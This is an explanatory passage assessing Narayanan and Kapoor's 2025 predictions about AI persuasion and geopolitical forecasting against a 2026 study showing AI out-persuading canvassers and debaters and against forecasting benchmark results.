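In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They reasoned that chance plays such a large part in both tasks that people already perform close to the limit.

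In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, elite competitive debaters and 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had each typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. The AI also increased real donations to charity by between 16.6 and 26.0 points over a control group, compared with 6.6 points for the canvassers. It shared concrete facts about what a donation would achieve, and participants rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging giving that the researchers measured.

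This does not refute the prediction, because giving to charity is not acting against one's own interest in the sense that Narayanan and Kapoor meant. In their 2025 essay, they had already discounted an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate voluntarily. But the result does undermine their reasoning. If skilled people were already near the limit of persuasion, AI should not have shifted attitudes almost twice as far.

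Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that canvassers usually work by voice and in person, so typing kept them from using some of their skills. Study participants have also agreed to listen, while a voter can close the door. Neither point explains why AI also beat debaters and laypeople, although the debaters may have been more used to speaking too. Even if the narrow prediction holds, it does little to reduce the concern about concentration of power, because a political party wants votes and donations, which people can give without thinking that they are harming themselves.

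The forecasting prediction has held up better. The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI models with human forecasters, has found that language models now forecast better than the median member of the public. In 2026 they still trailed superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, by about 20 percent, and the institute projected that they would catch up by mid-2027. Narayanan and Kapoor said only that AI would not meaningfully pull ahead, so catching up would not refute their prediction.

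They later explained that they do not think human forecasting has a fixed limit, since better polls and research done with AI can improve it. But they claim that forecasting differs from chess, where a machine wins by doing vastly more calculation. They think a trained team with fairly simple software can extract nearly everything useful from the available information. A fair test would therefore compare the best AI model with such a team on questions like elections. Letting the team use a frontier model as well would make the test much less informative, because any progress in AI would help both sides.

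A withheld model could be very valuable to a trader without forecasting much better than a good team. The Medallion fund made billions while reportedly being right only slightly more than half the time.
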